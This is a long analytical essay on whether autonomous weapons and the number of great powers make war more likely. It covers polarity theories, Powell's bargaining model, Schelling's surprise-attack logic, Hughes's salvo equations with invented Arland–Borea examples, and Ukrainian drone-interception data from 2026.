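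Faster detection might also give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, if militaries use it properly, could reduce accidents and help leaders gain time in a crisis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and analysts need 5 minutes to recognise the launch. Software that recognises it in 1 minute would leave a leader 11 minutes to decide instead of 7. This is a real benefit if the software is accurate, but a state could get it from a sensor and a program that advises people, without letting any weapon choose a target. Autonomous defences are more relevant to autonomous weapons, since a captain who trusts the ship's gun to stop a missile can wait to see whether anyone fires one.

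Pessimists reply that attackers can buy cheap drones too. Claesson and Carlander (2021), in *Are New and Emerging Technologies Game-Changers for Smaller Powers?*, note that Azerbaijan used Turkish-made drones to destroy many Armenian tanks and armoured vehicles in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. These cases show that drones do not automatically favour the defender, although most of the drones involved were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

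A small state's deterrent may also frighten its neighbour. Hoffmann (2026) finds that long-range strike weapons in the hands of small states are seen as intensely threatening, even though those states can carry out only some of the missions the weapons allow in theory. This objection applies to Hammes's proposal because it relies on long range and concealment. Arland cannot count drones hidden in Borea's sheds or be sure that Borea bought them only for defence. Arland would have less to fear from short-range weapons that can hit an invading force but not its cities.

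### Old technology and political motives

People who think the danger is overstated often point out that autonomy is nothing new. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The National Interest also cites the Soviet P-700 Granit anti-ship missile, which attacked in swarms and found its targets without direct human involvement. If autonomy alone made crises unmanageable, there should be some clear examples after four decades of such weapons.

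That record is reassuring about ship guns and anti-ship missiles, but it is weak evidence that upcoming systems, such as drones that hunt for soldiers in towns, will be safe. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but points out that engineers train the new systems instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Their supporters also want to use them in cities and ground operations, which are much less narrow settings than air defence.

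Talmadge argues more generally that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it, and that leaders who intend to escalate may seek weapons that let them. Her article on emerging technology and escalation, reviewed in South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, examines three Cold War cases to see whether technology drove escalation or merely helped leaders do what they already wanted. In one case, a 1954 strategy called MC 48, NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the means of carrying it out were still rudimentary. Policymakers became more cautious about escalation as the technology improved, the opposite of what one would expect if weapons drove policy.

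The review finds the same pattern in South Asia. Pakistan's 1999 operation in Kargil, a mountainous part of Kashmir, followed an old plan with political goals that predated its nuclear weapons. India launched air strikes on Pakistan in 2019 without the advanced Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed. But according to the review, technology may matter more in South Asia than it did in the Cold War, because India and Pakistan are neighbours, distrust each other deeply and differ in strength. Even a small improvement in one side's technology could make the other fear a first strike.

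Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, criticizes much of the literature for treating states as interchangeable, and argues that a technology's effects depend on who owns it. In his view, the United States and its allies are satisfied with the international order and would use new weapons to defend it, while Russia and China want to change it and might use them to seize territory. He notes that Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed rivals. He therefore recommends keeping the technology away from Russia and China instead of restricting it for everyone.

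Kroenig gives technology a larger role than his slogan about politics suggests. He thinks a new weapon can tempt a dissatisfied state to attack by shifting the balance of power, or by making its leader believe the balance has shifted. His distinction between dissatisfied states and others also leaves the security dilemma in place. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China, but stability in a crisis depends on whether Russian and Chinese leaders find it equally difficult.

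Pessimists can accept most of this and still worry. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), James Johnson agrees that AI alone is unlikely to transform strategy, but he expects it to worsen the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons and to speed up war. In *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) think the spread of emerging technologies to new actors puts strategic stability in doubt. And if a technology is sometimes necessary for escalation, as Talmadge allows, restricting it would sometimes prevent escalation, even though it is never the whole cause. The argument from politics is weakest when applied to accidents. Neither government in the strait wanted a fight, although whether they treated a dozen wrecked boats as a reason for war would still depend on politics.

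### What each view predicts

If Horowitz is right, we should see accidents mostly in the first years after a military adopts a new kind of autonomous weapon, and fewer as its officers gain experience. We should also see militaries keep people in control where they can tolerate the delay, and give up that control first in air defence and under heavy jamming. Early accidents would not settle the argument, because the pessimists expect them too. Horowitz's case would be weaker if experienced militaries kept responding to a rival's deployments by deploying weapons that their own testers considered unready.

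Hammes's view implies that large states will attack small neighbours less often once those neighbours own many cheap, dispersed weapons, and that any invasions will stall. The war in Ukraine is an imperfect test, because Ukraine built most of its drone force after Russia's full-scale invasion had begun. A small state that armed itself this way in peacetime would be a better test. If its larger neighbour responded by planning an earlier or heavier first strike, the weapons would have made the crisis worse.

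Talmadge and Kroenig would expect governments' aims to predict escalation better than their weapons do. States with similar autonomous forces should behave very differently if one is content with its borders and the other is not, and leaders should usually decide to escalate before they have the ideal weapon for it. Kroenig's argument is consistent with the United States using force against regional opponents such as Iran, but not with an American attack on Russia or China. The clearest evidence against both would be a war that two governments had wanted to avoid, but that began when their autonomous weapons fired on each other without orders.

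## Whether more great powers make war more or less likely

Talmadge and Kroenig look for the causes of war in what governments want. Many international relations theorists think the number of great powers matters too, because it affects how many rivals a government has to watch and how badly it needs allies. The modern debate took shape in 1964, when Kenneth Waltz argued that war is less likely with two great powers, and Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that it is less likely with several.

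### Two powers or several

Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two great powers are less likely to misjudge each other than several are. Each knows which state can threaten its survival, so it watches that state closely and responds to its moves. Each also relies mainly on its own army and industry. Losing an ally is rarely a disaster for a superpower, so it can refuse to follow its allies into a fight. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could make them back down without endangering its own security. With five great powers, a government has to guess who will fight on which side and how strong each combination would be. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) still held that uncertainty about relative strength makes competition among several powers more complicated.

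Waltz conceded that two powers may watch each other so closely that they overreact to small events. He thought overreaction less dangerous than miscalculation, because it leads to wasted money and limited wars rather than general war. But limited wars can be terrible for the people living where they are fought. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) points out that citizens of Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia would probably not call the Cold War peaceful.

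In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers grew. They argued that several powers would form cross-cutting ties, in which an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, so neither wants to ruin the relationship, whereas with only two camps every dispute sets the same states against each other. They also argued that an arms race requires a government to concentrate on one enemy, and a government with four rivals has less attention to spare for each. Waltz agreed that several rivals divide a government's attention but, as Wayman explains in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), he expected distracted governments to make more mistakes.

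Among *n* great powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make 1 pair, three make 3 and five make 10. If each pair's chance of war stayed the same as the number of powers grew, more powers would mean many more wars. But if each state divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets only 1/(*n* − 1) of it. The table uses an illustrative rate of one war a century for a pair of states that give each other their full attention.

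| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Wars per century if attention makes no difference | If risk falls with one side's attention | If risk depends on both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

In the last column, hostility builds up only if both sides concentrate on each other, so three powers have 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 wars. This is the only column in which more powers mean fewer wars. Deutsch and Singer used a threshold instead. If a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict, adding powers can push every pair below that minimum. With a minimum of 30%, five powers in the example would be safe from one another, but three would not.

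The weak point is the assumption that a government divides its attention equally among its rivals. A government with four rivals may give most of its attention to the one it fears, and that relationship is then about as tense as it would be in a two-power world. The calculation also treats each war as a fight between two states, although the worst great-power wars involved many.

Part of the disagreement is about what "stability" means. Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if no state came to dominate it, most of its members survived and large-scale war did not occur. They thought tightly divided two-power systems were considerably less stable than systems with many powers, but admitted that even systems with many powers destroy themselves in the long run. They hoped that a gradual move to more powers in the 1960s would give the world time to find a more dependable basis for order, provided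 the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed.

### One dominant power

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that war is least likely when a single power dominates. In his view, the United States was so far ahead after the Soviet collapse that no state could realistically compete for its position, and the lesser powers had less reason to compete with one another. Others add that a dominant state can suppress small conflicts before they grow.

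The political scientist Nuno Monteiro objects that a system with one dominant power encourages a different kind of war, in which that power fights smaller states or insurgents who reject its demands, as the United States did in the Balkans and the Middle East. The smaller states have no rival great power to protect them. The Stimson Center supports Monteiro by noting that wars between states have become rarer over the past 30 years while civil wars have become more common. This trend supports his argument only loosely, because many civil wars have little to do with the dominant power.

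The absence of great-power war under a single great power is also weak evidence that such a system prevents war, because a great-power war requires at least two great powers. Wohlforth needs to show that the single power's dominance lasts or that it ends without war.

### Shifts in power and the division of benefits

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski began and later developed with Jacek Kugler, holds that the danger of war rises when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Organski thought peace was safest when one side was much stronger, because the strong state could get what it wanted without fighting and the weak one would be foolish to fight. Balance-of-power theorists think almost the opposite, that equality restrains all sides.

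Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, shows why both views can sound right. When a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. Powell built a model of two states bargaining over territory to see which effect is stronger. The states take turns proposing a division, and either can accept the other's offer, reject it or attack.

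In an invented example, Arland holds 30 of 100 disputed islands and Borea holds the other 70. The winner of a war would take them all, but each side would lose the equivalent of 10 islands by fighting. If Arland has a 30% chance of winning, it can expect 30 − 10 = 20 islands from a war, which is less than the 30 it has. Borea can expect 70 − 10 = 60, which is also less than it has. Neither wants to fight, although their power is far from equal. If Arland's chance then rises to 50%, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 islands from a war and will no longer accept 30, so the risk of war appears when the two states become equally powerful.

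More generally, let *q* be Arland's present share of the islands, *p* its chance of winning and *c* its cost of fighting, measured as a share of the islands. If Arland values every island equally, it prefers war to its present share when *p* − *c* > *q*. Powell finds that the chance of war is zero while the gap between the distribution of power and the existing division is small, and generally grows as the gap widens. Equal power is safest only if the states also hold equal shares.

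Arland and Borea can still avoid war in the example, because any deal that gives Arland between 40 and 60 islands is better for both sides than fighting. In Powell's model, they always find such a deal if each knows how willing the other is to fight, but they usually don't know. Borea may offer 41 islands, thinking that Arland's leaders consider war as bad as losing 10 islands, when they consider it only as bad as losing 5 and would rather fight than take fewer than 45.

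This helps explain why the studies Powell lists disagree. Siverson and Tennefoss found that peace was more likely when power was equal, Kim and Moul each found that it was more likely when power was unequal, and Maoz found no significant relation. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equal power was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. A researcher who measures how strong states are, but not what each one holds, will group satisfied equals with dissatisfied ones, so results could easily vary with the period.

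Powell's model has only two states, their relative strength never changes, and neither gains an advantage by attacking first, so the model cannot represent the admirals in the strait. In a real power transition, a declining state may attack because it expects to be weaker later, even if it likes the present division. The number of powers may matter in this case after all. Dale Copeland argues that when there are several great powers, they are more careful about starting wars they might lose. A declining state with one rival has to beat only that rival, but among five powers it could win and still be too exhausted to resist a third power.

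### Allies who drag and allies who wait

When there are several great powers, most of them need allies. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, describes two ways that relying on allies can go wrong. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, a state leaves the fighting to others and hopes they exhaust the aggressor.

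The standard example of the chain gang is the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany felt surrounded and Austria-Hungary was its only European ally, so it promised support when Austria-Hungary quarrelled with Serbia over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria-Hungary then made demands that Serbia could not fully accept, Russia mobilised, and Germany put its plan for a two-front war into action. Wayman sees the same pattern in the war between Athens and Sparta, which grew out of a quarrel between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra. Athens could not let Corinth capture Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth.

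In the 1930s the danger was buck-passing. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany, which could therefore deal with its opponents separately. Christensen and Snyder explain the difference from 1914 by what leaders believed about the offence-defence balance. In 1914 leaders thought attack was easy, so an ally might collapse within weeks unless they joined in at once. After the trench warfare of the First World War, many thought defence was strong, so they could safely wait. Both beliefs proved badly wrong, which suggests that alliances are hard to predict from the actual weapons.

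Three powers are an unusual case because each has few possible partners. R. Harrison Wagner argued that three roughly equal powers should be peaceful, since the third will always rescue a victim to stop the attacker from becoming too strong. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, replies that if two of them combine, the third has no possible ally. To illustrate alliance choices among unequal powers, he uses Randall Schweller's example in which A has 9 points of power, B has 6 and C has 3. If C helps A destroy B, C ends with 5 points but faces an A with 13. If C helps B destroy A, C ends with 6 and faces a B with 12. C does better by joining the weaker side, but is in a bad position either way.

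### What the historical record shows

There are few great-power wars to study. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts on average one a decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. This peace is the longest in 500 years. Most of it falls in a period with two great powers and then one, and all of it falls within the nuclear age. The two superpowers may have avoided fighting because there were only two of them, or because each could destroy the other. Waltz later wrote that nuclear weapons would restore much of the simplicity of a two-power world even if there were several powers. So the case that did most to make his theory famous cannot really test it. According to *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability*, arms-control theorists generally see additional nuclear powers as a danger in themselves.

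The other side similarly cites the long peace of nineteenth-century Europe, although great powers fought in the Crimea in the 1850s, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The Stimson Center says the settlement of 1815 produced an understanding among the major powers that lasted almost a century. Latham (2024), in *Is multipolarity destined to destabilize the world?*, offers that arrangement, the Concert of Europe, as a model for today, but calls the overall record of systems with several powers mixed at best.

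Wayman tried to test both theories on the major powers from 1815 to 1965. He separated the distribution of strength from the pattern of alliances, since several strong states can form two blocs. For example, Europe in the Second World War had several great powers in two hostile camps, while by the early 1970s it had two superpowers but looser camps. The two measures were almost uncorrelated over the whole period, so scholars who simply call a system "bipolar" may be confusing the two.

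Wayman called strength bipolar when the top two states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. By this measure, strength was spread among several powers 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars between states began in those years. Wars were therefore no more frequent when power was spread out, but they were larger. Three-quarters of them were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began under concentrated power were of low magnitude.

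This gives Waltz some support, but Wayman's measure of bipolarity doesn't quite match Waltz's two-power world. Wayman counts about two-thirds of the 150 years as bipolar, so most of the bipolar years must have come before 1945, when there were several great powers by any usual count. Two enormous wars also account for much of the difference in size.

The evidence on alliances is more mixed. Looser blocs tended to be followed by less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but by more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century both caused wars and made governments leave alliances to keep their options open, though he could not test this. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who counted blocs among all states instead of only the major powers, found that more blocs went with more war in the twentieth century. His method makes small groupings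 surprisingly important. In 1960, a cluster of just Finland and Mongolia raised the number of blocs from 10 to 11 and the number of pairs of blocs from 45 to 55, the same increase that adding NATO would have produced.

Motin looks much further back, because there is no clear case of three great powers in the modern era. He studies the kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. He counts "central wars", meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and could destroy at least one of them. There were nine in these periods, which total 174 years, or one every 19 years. By his count, there was one every 35 years with two great powers and one every 39 years with more than three. The second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none.

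Nine wars are too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. If wars broke out at random at a constant rate, nine in 174 years would be compatible with a true average anywhere between one every 10 years and one every 42. The count also depends on judgement. Motin leaves out one war between Egypt and Macedon as too limited, and says one could treat the whole Three Kingdoms period as a single conflict.

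He chose cases that differed in almost everything except the number of powers, so that any shared pattern would probably come from that number. But in each case the great powers were also fighting over the remains of a larger empire, which most of them hoped to reunite. States with that ambition might have fought just as often if there had been two of them or five.

The comparison also changes with the dataset. Using a larger one, Motin finds one central war every 31 years with two great powers and one every 85 years with more than three. By this count, central wars were almost three times as frequent in the system Waltz preferred as in the one he warned against. Joseph Grieco concludes that there is very little reason, in logic or evidence, to think that the number of powers affects the chance of war. That may go too far, since Wayman's results on the size of wars suggest some effect, but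 the historical record does not justify preferring either two powers or several.

### How many great powers there are now

Scholars disagree about how many great powers there are today. The Stimson Center describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China lead but Japan, India, Germany, Britain, France and Turkey also matter. It compares several measures of national strength and argues that power is spreading to middle-sized states. According to figures it quotes from Mark Leonard, the American and communist camps together produced 88% of the world's output in 1950, and the same countries now produce 57%. States outside the two camps accounted for about 1% of military spending in the 1960s and now account for 15%.

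Øystein Tunsjø thinks the system is bipolar, because no third state comes close to either the United States or China in combined capabilities. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth think it is still partly unipolar, citing America's global military reach and the dollar. Motin counts three great powers, including Russia, because his criteria are large armed forces, nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and an arms industry that can sustain both.

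These writers disagree less about the facts than about which states count as great powers. India and Turkey can refuse to take sides between Washington and Beijing, which is good evidence that the middle powers have gained influence, but not that either could fight the United States or China on roughly equal terms. Tunsjø's count is probably more relevant to Waltz's argument, unless the two leading states now need their allies so much that they would have to follow them into a war. The Stimson Center's broader count makes more sense for the argument about cross-cutting ties.

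None of these theories considered autonomous weapons. Deutsch and Singer noted that they had left out radical changes in how effective weapons are. If software can track every rival's forces at once, attention becomes less scarce, and extra rivals may do less to calm each relationship. Autonomous weapons could also change how governments treat their allies. Governments that expect a swarm to overrun a country in days have a reason to join an ally's war immediately, as governments did in 1914. Those that agree with Hammes that cheap weapons make conquest slow and painful may be more tempted to let a neighbour fight alone.

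## What commanders gain, and whether it rewards striking first

Whether a swarm could overrun a country in days or only slow an invader depends on what autonomy adds to a fighting force. Commanders want autonomous weapons because they can react faster, be fielded in larger numbers, operate without a radio link, stay in action longer and fight without risking a crew. Each of these advantages can help an attacker, a defender or whichever side strikes first. A state that expects an invasion may strike first to protect itself, so the side that strikes first is not always the aggressor.

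### What autonomy adds in battle

Fast reactions mainly help the side under attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) notes that the US Navy could lose a ship while waiting for a sailor's approval, which is why crews can set the Close-In Weapon System to fire by itself. Fast attacks give the advantage to whoever launches first. The same software may provide both capabilities, so a rival cannot easily tell which one a navy is buying.

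Autonomy lets a military use more drones because they need fewer operators. Leys describes a US research project called CODE, in which one person, or nobody, would direct a group of drones, whereas a remotely controlled Predator needs several operators. Large numbers help an attacker because the attacker chooses where to use them. In an invented example, Borea spreads 100 interceptors evenly over ten bases, and each interceptor can stop one drone. If Arland sends 60 drones at one base, the ten interceptors there stop ten drones and the other 50 get through. But Borea still has nine bases, so large numbers also help a defender that spreads its forces out.

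Weapons that need no radio link can keep fighting after an enemy jams their signals or destroys their satellites. Leys expects a capable enemy to attack such links early in a war. A remotely controlled force is a tempting target because a single strike on its communications could disable all of it, and an autonomous force removes that temptation. However, Altmann and Sauer point out that radio silence also makes weapons harder to detect, which helps a surprise attack.

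Small drones soon run out of power, but some naval weapons can wait underwater for long periods. The American CAPTOR is a torpedo in a capsule that waits until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship. Weapons like this favour the defender if they lie off its coast, where only an invader would meet them. If Arland put them outside Borea's main harbour before a war, they would remove Borea's warning time and reward Arland for moving first. They may also be hard to stop. In one of Leys's scenarios, a war between the United States and China cuts American submersibles off from their commanders. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that cannot receive the news sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the talks.

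Commanders can take risks with an uncrewed weapon that they would not ask people to take. It can turn more sharply than a pilot could endure, and it can use all its fuel on the outward flight because it doesn't have to return. This mostly helps attackers, who have to operate in enemy territory. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could hold its fire until an attack was confirmed. That helps if Arland can accept losing a boat or two while it finds out what is happening, but it helps little if the opening volley would destroy most of the patrol.

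### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A reward for striking first can make two states fight even though both would prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling explains this with a burglary in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

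Suppose Arland would lose 40 by striking first, 100 if Borea struck first, and nothing if peace held (these numbers are invented too). By the same calculation as for the patrol boats, striking looks better once Arland puts the chance of an attack above 40%. Schelling states the rule in terms of two mistakes. If Arland attacks when Borea would have stayed at peace, it loses 40 needlessly. If Arland waits and Borea attacks, it loses 60 more than it would have lost by striking. Striking is therefore better when the odds of an attack are above 40 to 60, which is the same as a chance above 40%.

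If autonomous weapons cut the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10%, and a fairly weak suspicion is enough to start a war. But the threshold is the ratio of that loss to the loss from being struck first, so autonomy could also raise the threshold by reducing the second loss. If dispersal and better defences cut the second loss from 100 to 25, the threshold would return to 40%.

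Cheap drones alone would also not lower the threshold from 40% to 10%. Perhaps 15 of the 40 points come from the loss of crews and aircraft, and the other 25 from Borea's retaliation and the damage to trade. Replacing the aircraft with disposable drones might remove most of the 15, which would lower the threshold to about 25%. To reach 10%, Arland would need weapons that destroyed most of Borea's ability to retaliate.

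The two admirals in the strait seem to face a spiral, in which each is afraid because the other is afraid. Schelling tested this idea and found that calm calculation does not produce such a spiral. Suppose Arland and Borea each have a 15% chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a reckless leader, and both governments know this. If each would strike out of fear only when the chance of being attacked exceeded a threshold of 40%, neither would do so. Each knows this about the other, so neither's estimate of the danger rises above 15%. The chance that at least one of them attacks is about 28%. If new weapons lower both thresholds to 10%, both attack at once. In this model, better first-strike weapons may make no difference until they push the threshold below the existing level of suspicion, and then they make war certain. One dangerous state is enough to cause this, because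 if Borea's 15% is above Arland's threshold, Arland will strike, and Borea, knowing this, will strike too, however peaceful Arland was to begin with.

Real governments do not know these probabilities, and Schelling describes two ways in which fear can still grow by degrees. The first is nervousness. If fright makes the householder more likely to shoot by mistake, and the burglar notices, both become steadily more dangerous. The second is an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system detects more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. When Arland fears an attack, it makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack Borea by mistake. Borea then has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

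Both states would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but Schelling doubts they could check such an agreement, because it depends on how long each would wait in a future emergency. He suggests that they instead limit their visible ability to attack by surprise, and that the richer one might pay to improve the other's warning system. He compares them to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. For autonomous weapons, this reasoning favours rules about where boats may patrol over promises about how their software will behave.

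### How much a first volley is worth

Schelling's argument takes the reward for striking first as given. Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer and analyst, developed a simple way to estimate it. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), two fleets fire volleys of missiles at each other. Each ship fires a certain number of accurate shots, stops a certain number of incoming ones and can take a certain number of hits before it is out of action. The number of ships that a volley knocks out is

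(shots fired − shots stopped) ÷ hits needed per ship.

Suppose two invented countries, Arland and Borea, have 10 armed boats each. Each boat fires 3 accurate shots and can stop 2 incoming shots, and 2 hits put a boat out of action. If both sides fire at the same moment, each faces 30 shots and stops 20. The other 10 hit, and each side loses 5 boats.

If Arland fires first, Borea loses 5 boats before it can respond. Borea's 5 remaining boats fire 15 shots, but Arland's 10 boats can stop 20, so Arland loses nothing. Firing first makes an otherwise even fight one-sided. If every boat can stop 3 shots instead of 2, no shot gets through and it makes no difference who fires first.

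The table also gives Schelling's threshold, assuming that each side's other losses from a war are equivalent to 5 boats, whoever starts it. In the first row, Arland loses the equivalent of 5 boats in total if it strikes first and 10 if Borea does, so the threshold is 50%.

| Each boat fires | Each boat stops | Boats each side loses if both fire together | Boats the victim of a first strike loses | Chance of attack at which striking first looks better |
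|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Never |

One extra shot per boat doubles the damage, and one extra interception removes it. This sensitivity is a feature of the model, and Hughes found that such unstable results become more likely as firepower outgrows a force's ability to survive hits. Small uncrewed boats are likely to have this problem because they can carry powerful weapons but may sink after one hit.

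Building more boats does not help if both sides do it. With 20 boats each, a first strike knocks out 10, still half the fleet. If only Arland builds more, and has 20 boats to Borea's 10, it can stop 40 shots while Borea can fire only 30. Arland's 60 shots destroy Borea's whole fleet whoever goes first. The reward for moving first is therefore greatest when the sides are fairly close in strength, which suggests that a power transition could be a bad time for rivals to own such weapons.

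Fast reactions can remove the advantage of striking first. If Borea's software launches a return volley before Arland's shots arrive, Arland also loses 5 boats and gains nothing by going first. This is the best strategic argument for letting machines return fire, but it depends on the software not mistaking something harmless, such as sunlight, for a missile.

Hiding can also protect a fleet. Hughes adds a factor for scouting, the ability to find and track the enemy. If Arland's scouting lets it aim only two-thirds of its shots, 20 arrive and Borea stops them all. Borea still has all 10 boats and can knock out 5 of Arland's if it can find them. An attacker who is unsure where the targets are takes a serious risk by firing first.

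Hughes designed the model for warships and does not think it can predict a battle, because nobody knows the right inputs beforehand. The model assumes that the two fleets are within range of each other, that an attacker spreads its shots evenly and that a defence stops every shot until it runs out of capacity. It also treats a ship and the missiles it fires as separate. A drone that crashes into its target is both, so the model suits the trucks and ships that launch such drones better than the drones themselves.

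Even so, naval history supports the general idea. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) extends the model to cases in which one side fires first. In one example, a ship that fires first is worth 1.74 identical ships that fire second. Armstrong also applies the model to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, in which American and Japanese aircraft carriers attacked each other at about the same time. His results suggest that striking first would have helped the Americans more than having an extra carrier.

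The reward for striking first in carrier warfare did not last. In the four big carrier battles of 1942, air attacks put 13 of the 23 carriers involved out of action, and Hughes concludes that a side won handsomely only by attacking effectively first. By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so strong that he had to add defence to his equations to match the results. Carriers and aircraft were still the main weapons, but winning with the first blow had become much harder. With autonomous weapons, the reward for striking first could also change over time, and it could rise or fall.

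### Attack and interception over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides by far the most data on attacks with large numbers of drones. Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, in October 2026, and Ukraine shot down 4,859 of them, or 75%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Ukraine shot down 89% of the conventional Shaheds but only 66% of the faster jet-powered ones.

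The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 2,688 jet-powered drones. Together, the two sets of figures imply that Russia launched about 4,100 jet-powered drones, which made up about 63% of the Shaheds launched but roughly 85% of those Ukraine failed to shoot down.

Defence had looked stronger in the spring. Ukraine was using interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy larger ones. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reported that they accounted for 30% of the Russian drones destroyed by the end of winter. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Ukraine gained the advantage in May, and Russian launches fell. Russia then sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions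 widened again. Ukraine had to develop faster interceptors and start mass-producing them.

Ukraine's weekly interception rate for Russia's jet-powered drones had reached 77% by late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). In early December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). To get 100 jet-powered drones past the defences, Russia needed to launch about 290 at October's rate and 500 at December's. It would have needed to launch about 900 conventional Shaheds to get the same number through.

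Costs have moved in the defender's favour too. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that a Patriot missile costs over $3 million and a Shahed as little as $35,000 to make, so the missile can cost about 85 times as much as the drone it shoots down. An interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds a little over 60% of the time. If a crew that misses can try again, each successful interception costs roughly $5,000 to $8,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the Shahed. These figures date from March, before the jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers, and faster interceptors may cost more.

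A cost advantage for the defender does not stop an attacker who is willing to accept heavy losses. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* notes that Russia has often accepted losing more than 75% of its drones to wear down Ukraine's defences. Russia also sends decoys and Gerberas, a simpler kind of drone, and Ukraine has to deal with these too. Of the 4,455 slower drones in the ministry's October total, only about half can have been Shaheds.

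Crisis stability depends less on how many drones get through than on whether they destroy the other side's ability to strike back. The war in Ukraine is fairly reassuring on this point, because neither side's drones have come close to disarming the other. Russia's defence ministry said that it shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November and a record 1,441 in one night, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). It did not say how many Ukraine launched, so these figures give no interception rate, and a government at war has reasons to exaggerate. But even half the monthly figure would mean that Ukraine could still launch very large attacks after nearly five years of Russian bombardment.

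This evidence is mainly about cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers. Most Shaheds fly to a location someone chose in advance, and interceptors have human crews. Better target recognition could help attackers find mobile launchers and help defenders hit more drones with fewer people. The war has not yet shown which effect would be larger.

### The first hours of a crisis

Ukraine's interception rates are averages from a country that has been on alert for years, but a defender in the first hours of a war may not be ready. In the example with 10 boats a side, suppose surprise halves the defence, so that each of Borea's boats stops 1 shot instead of 2. Arland's 30 shots then produce 20 hits, enough to knock out Borea's whole fleet instead of half of it.

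Borea could avoid this by putting its crews on alert as soon as the crisis began. Arland would then gain less by striking first, but it might see crews arming their launchers and conclude that Borea was about to attack. Defences that are always ready avoid this problem, though they cost more in peacetime.

A defender also has no time to adapt in the first hours of a war. Ukraine needed about half a year to raise its success rate against jet-powered drones to 80%. A country that met a new weapon on the first night would have to fight with the weapons it already had, and the number of interceptors within range would matter much more than their price. An attacker could also combine drones with faster missiles, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine still describe ballistic missiles as a significant challenge. However, an attacker can surprise its rival only once. In a long war Russia can send another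 few hundred drones the next night, but a state that wants to disarm its rival has to hit most of the important targets before the rival reacts.

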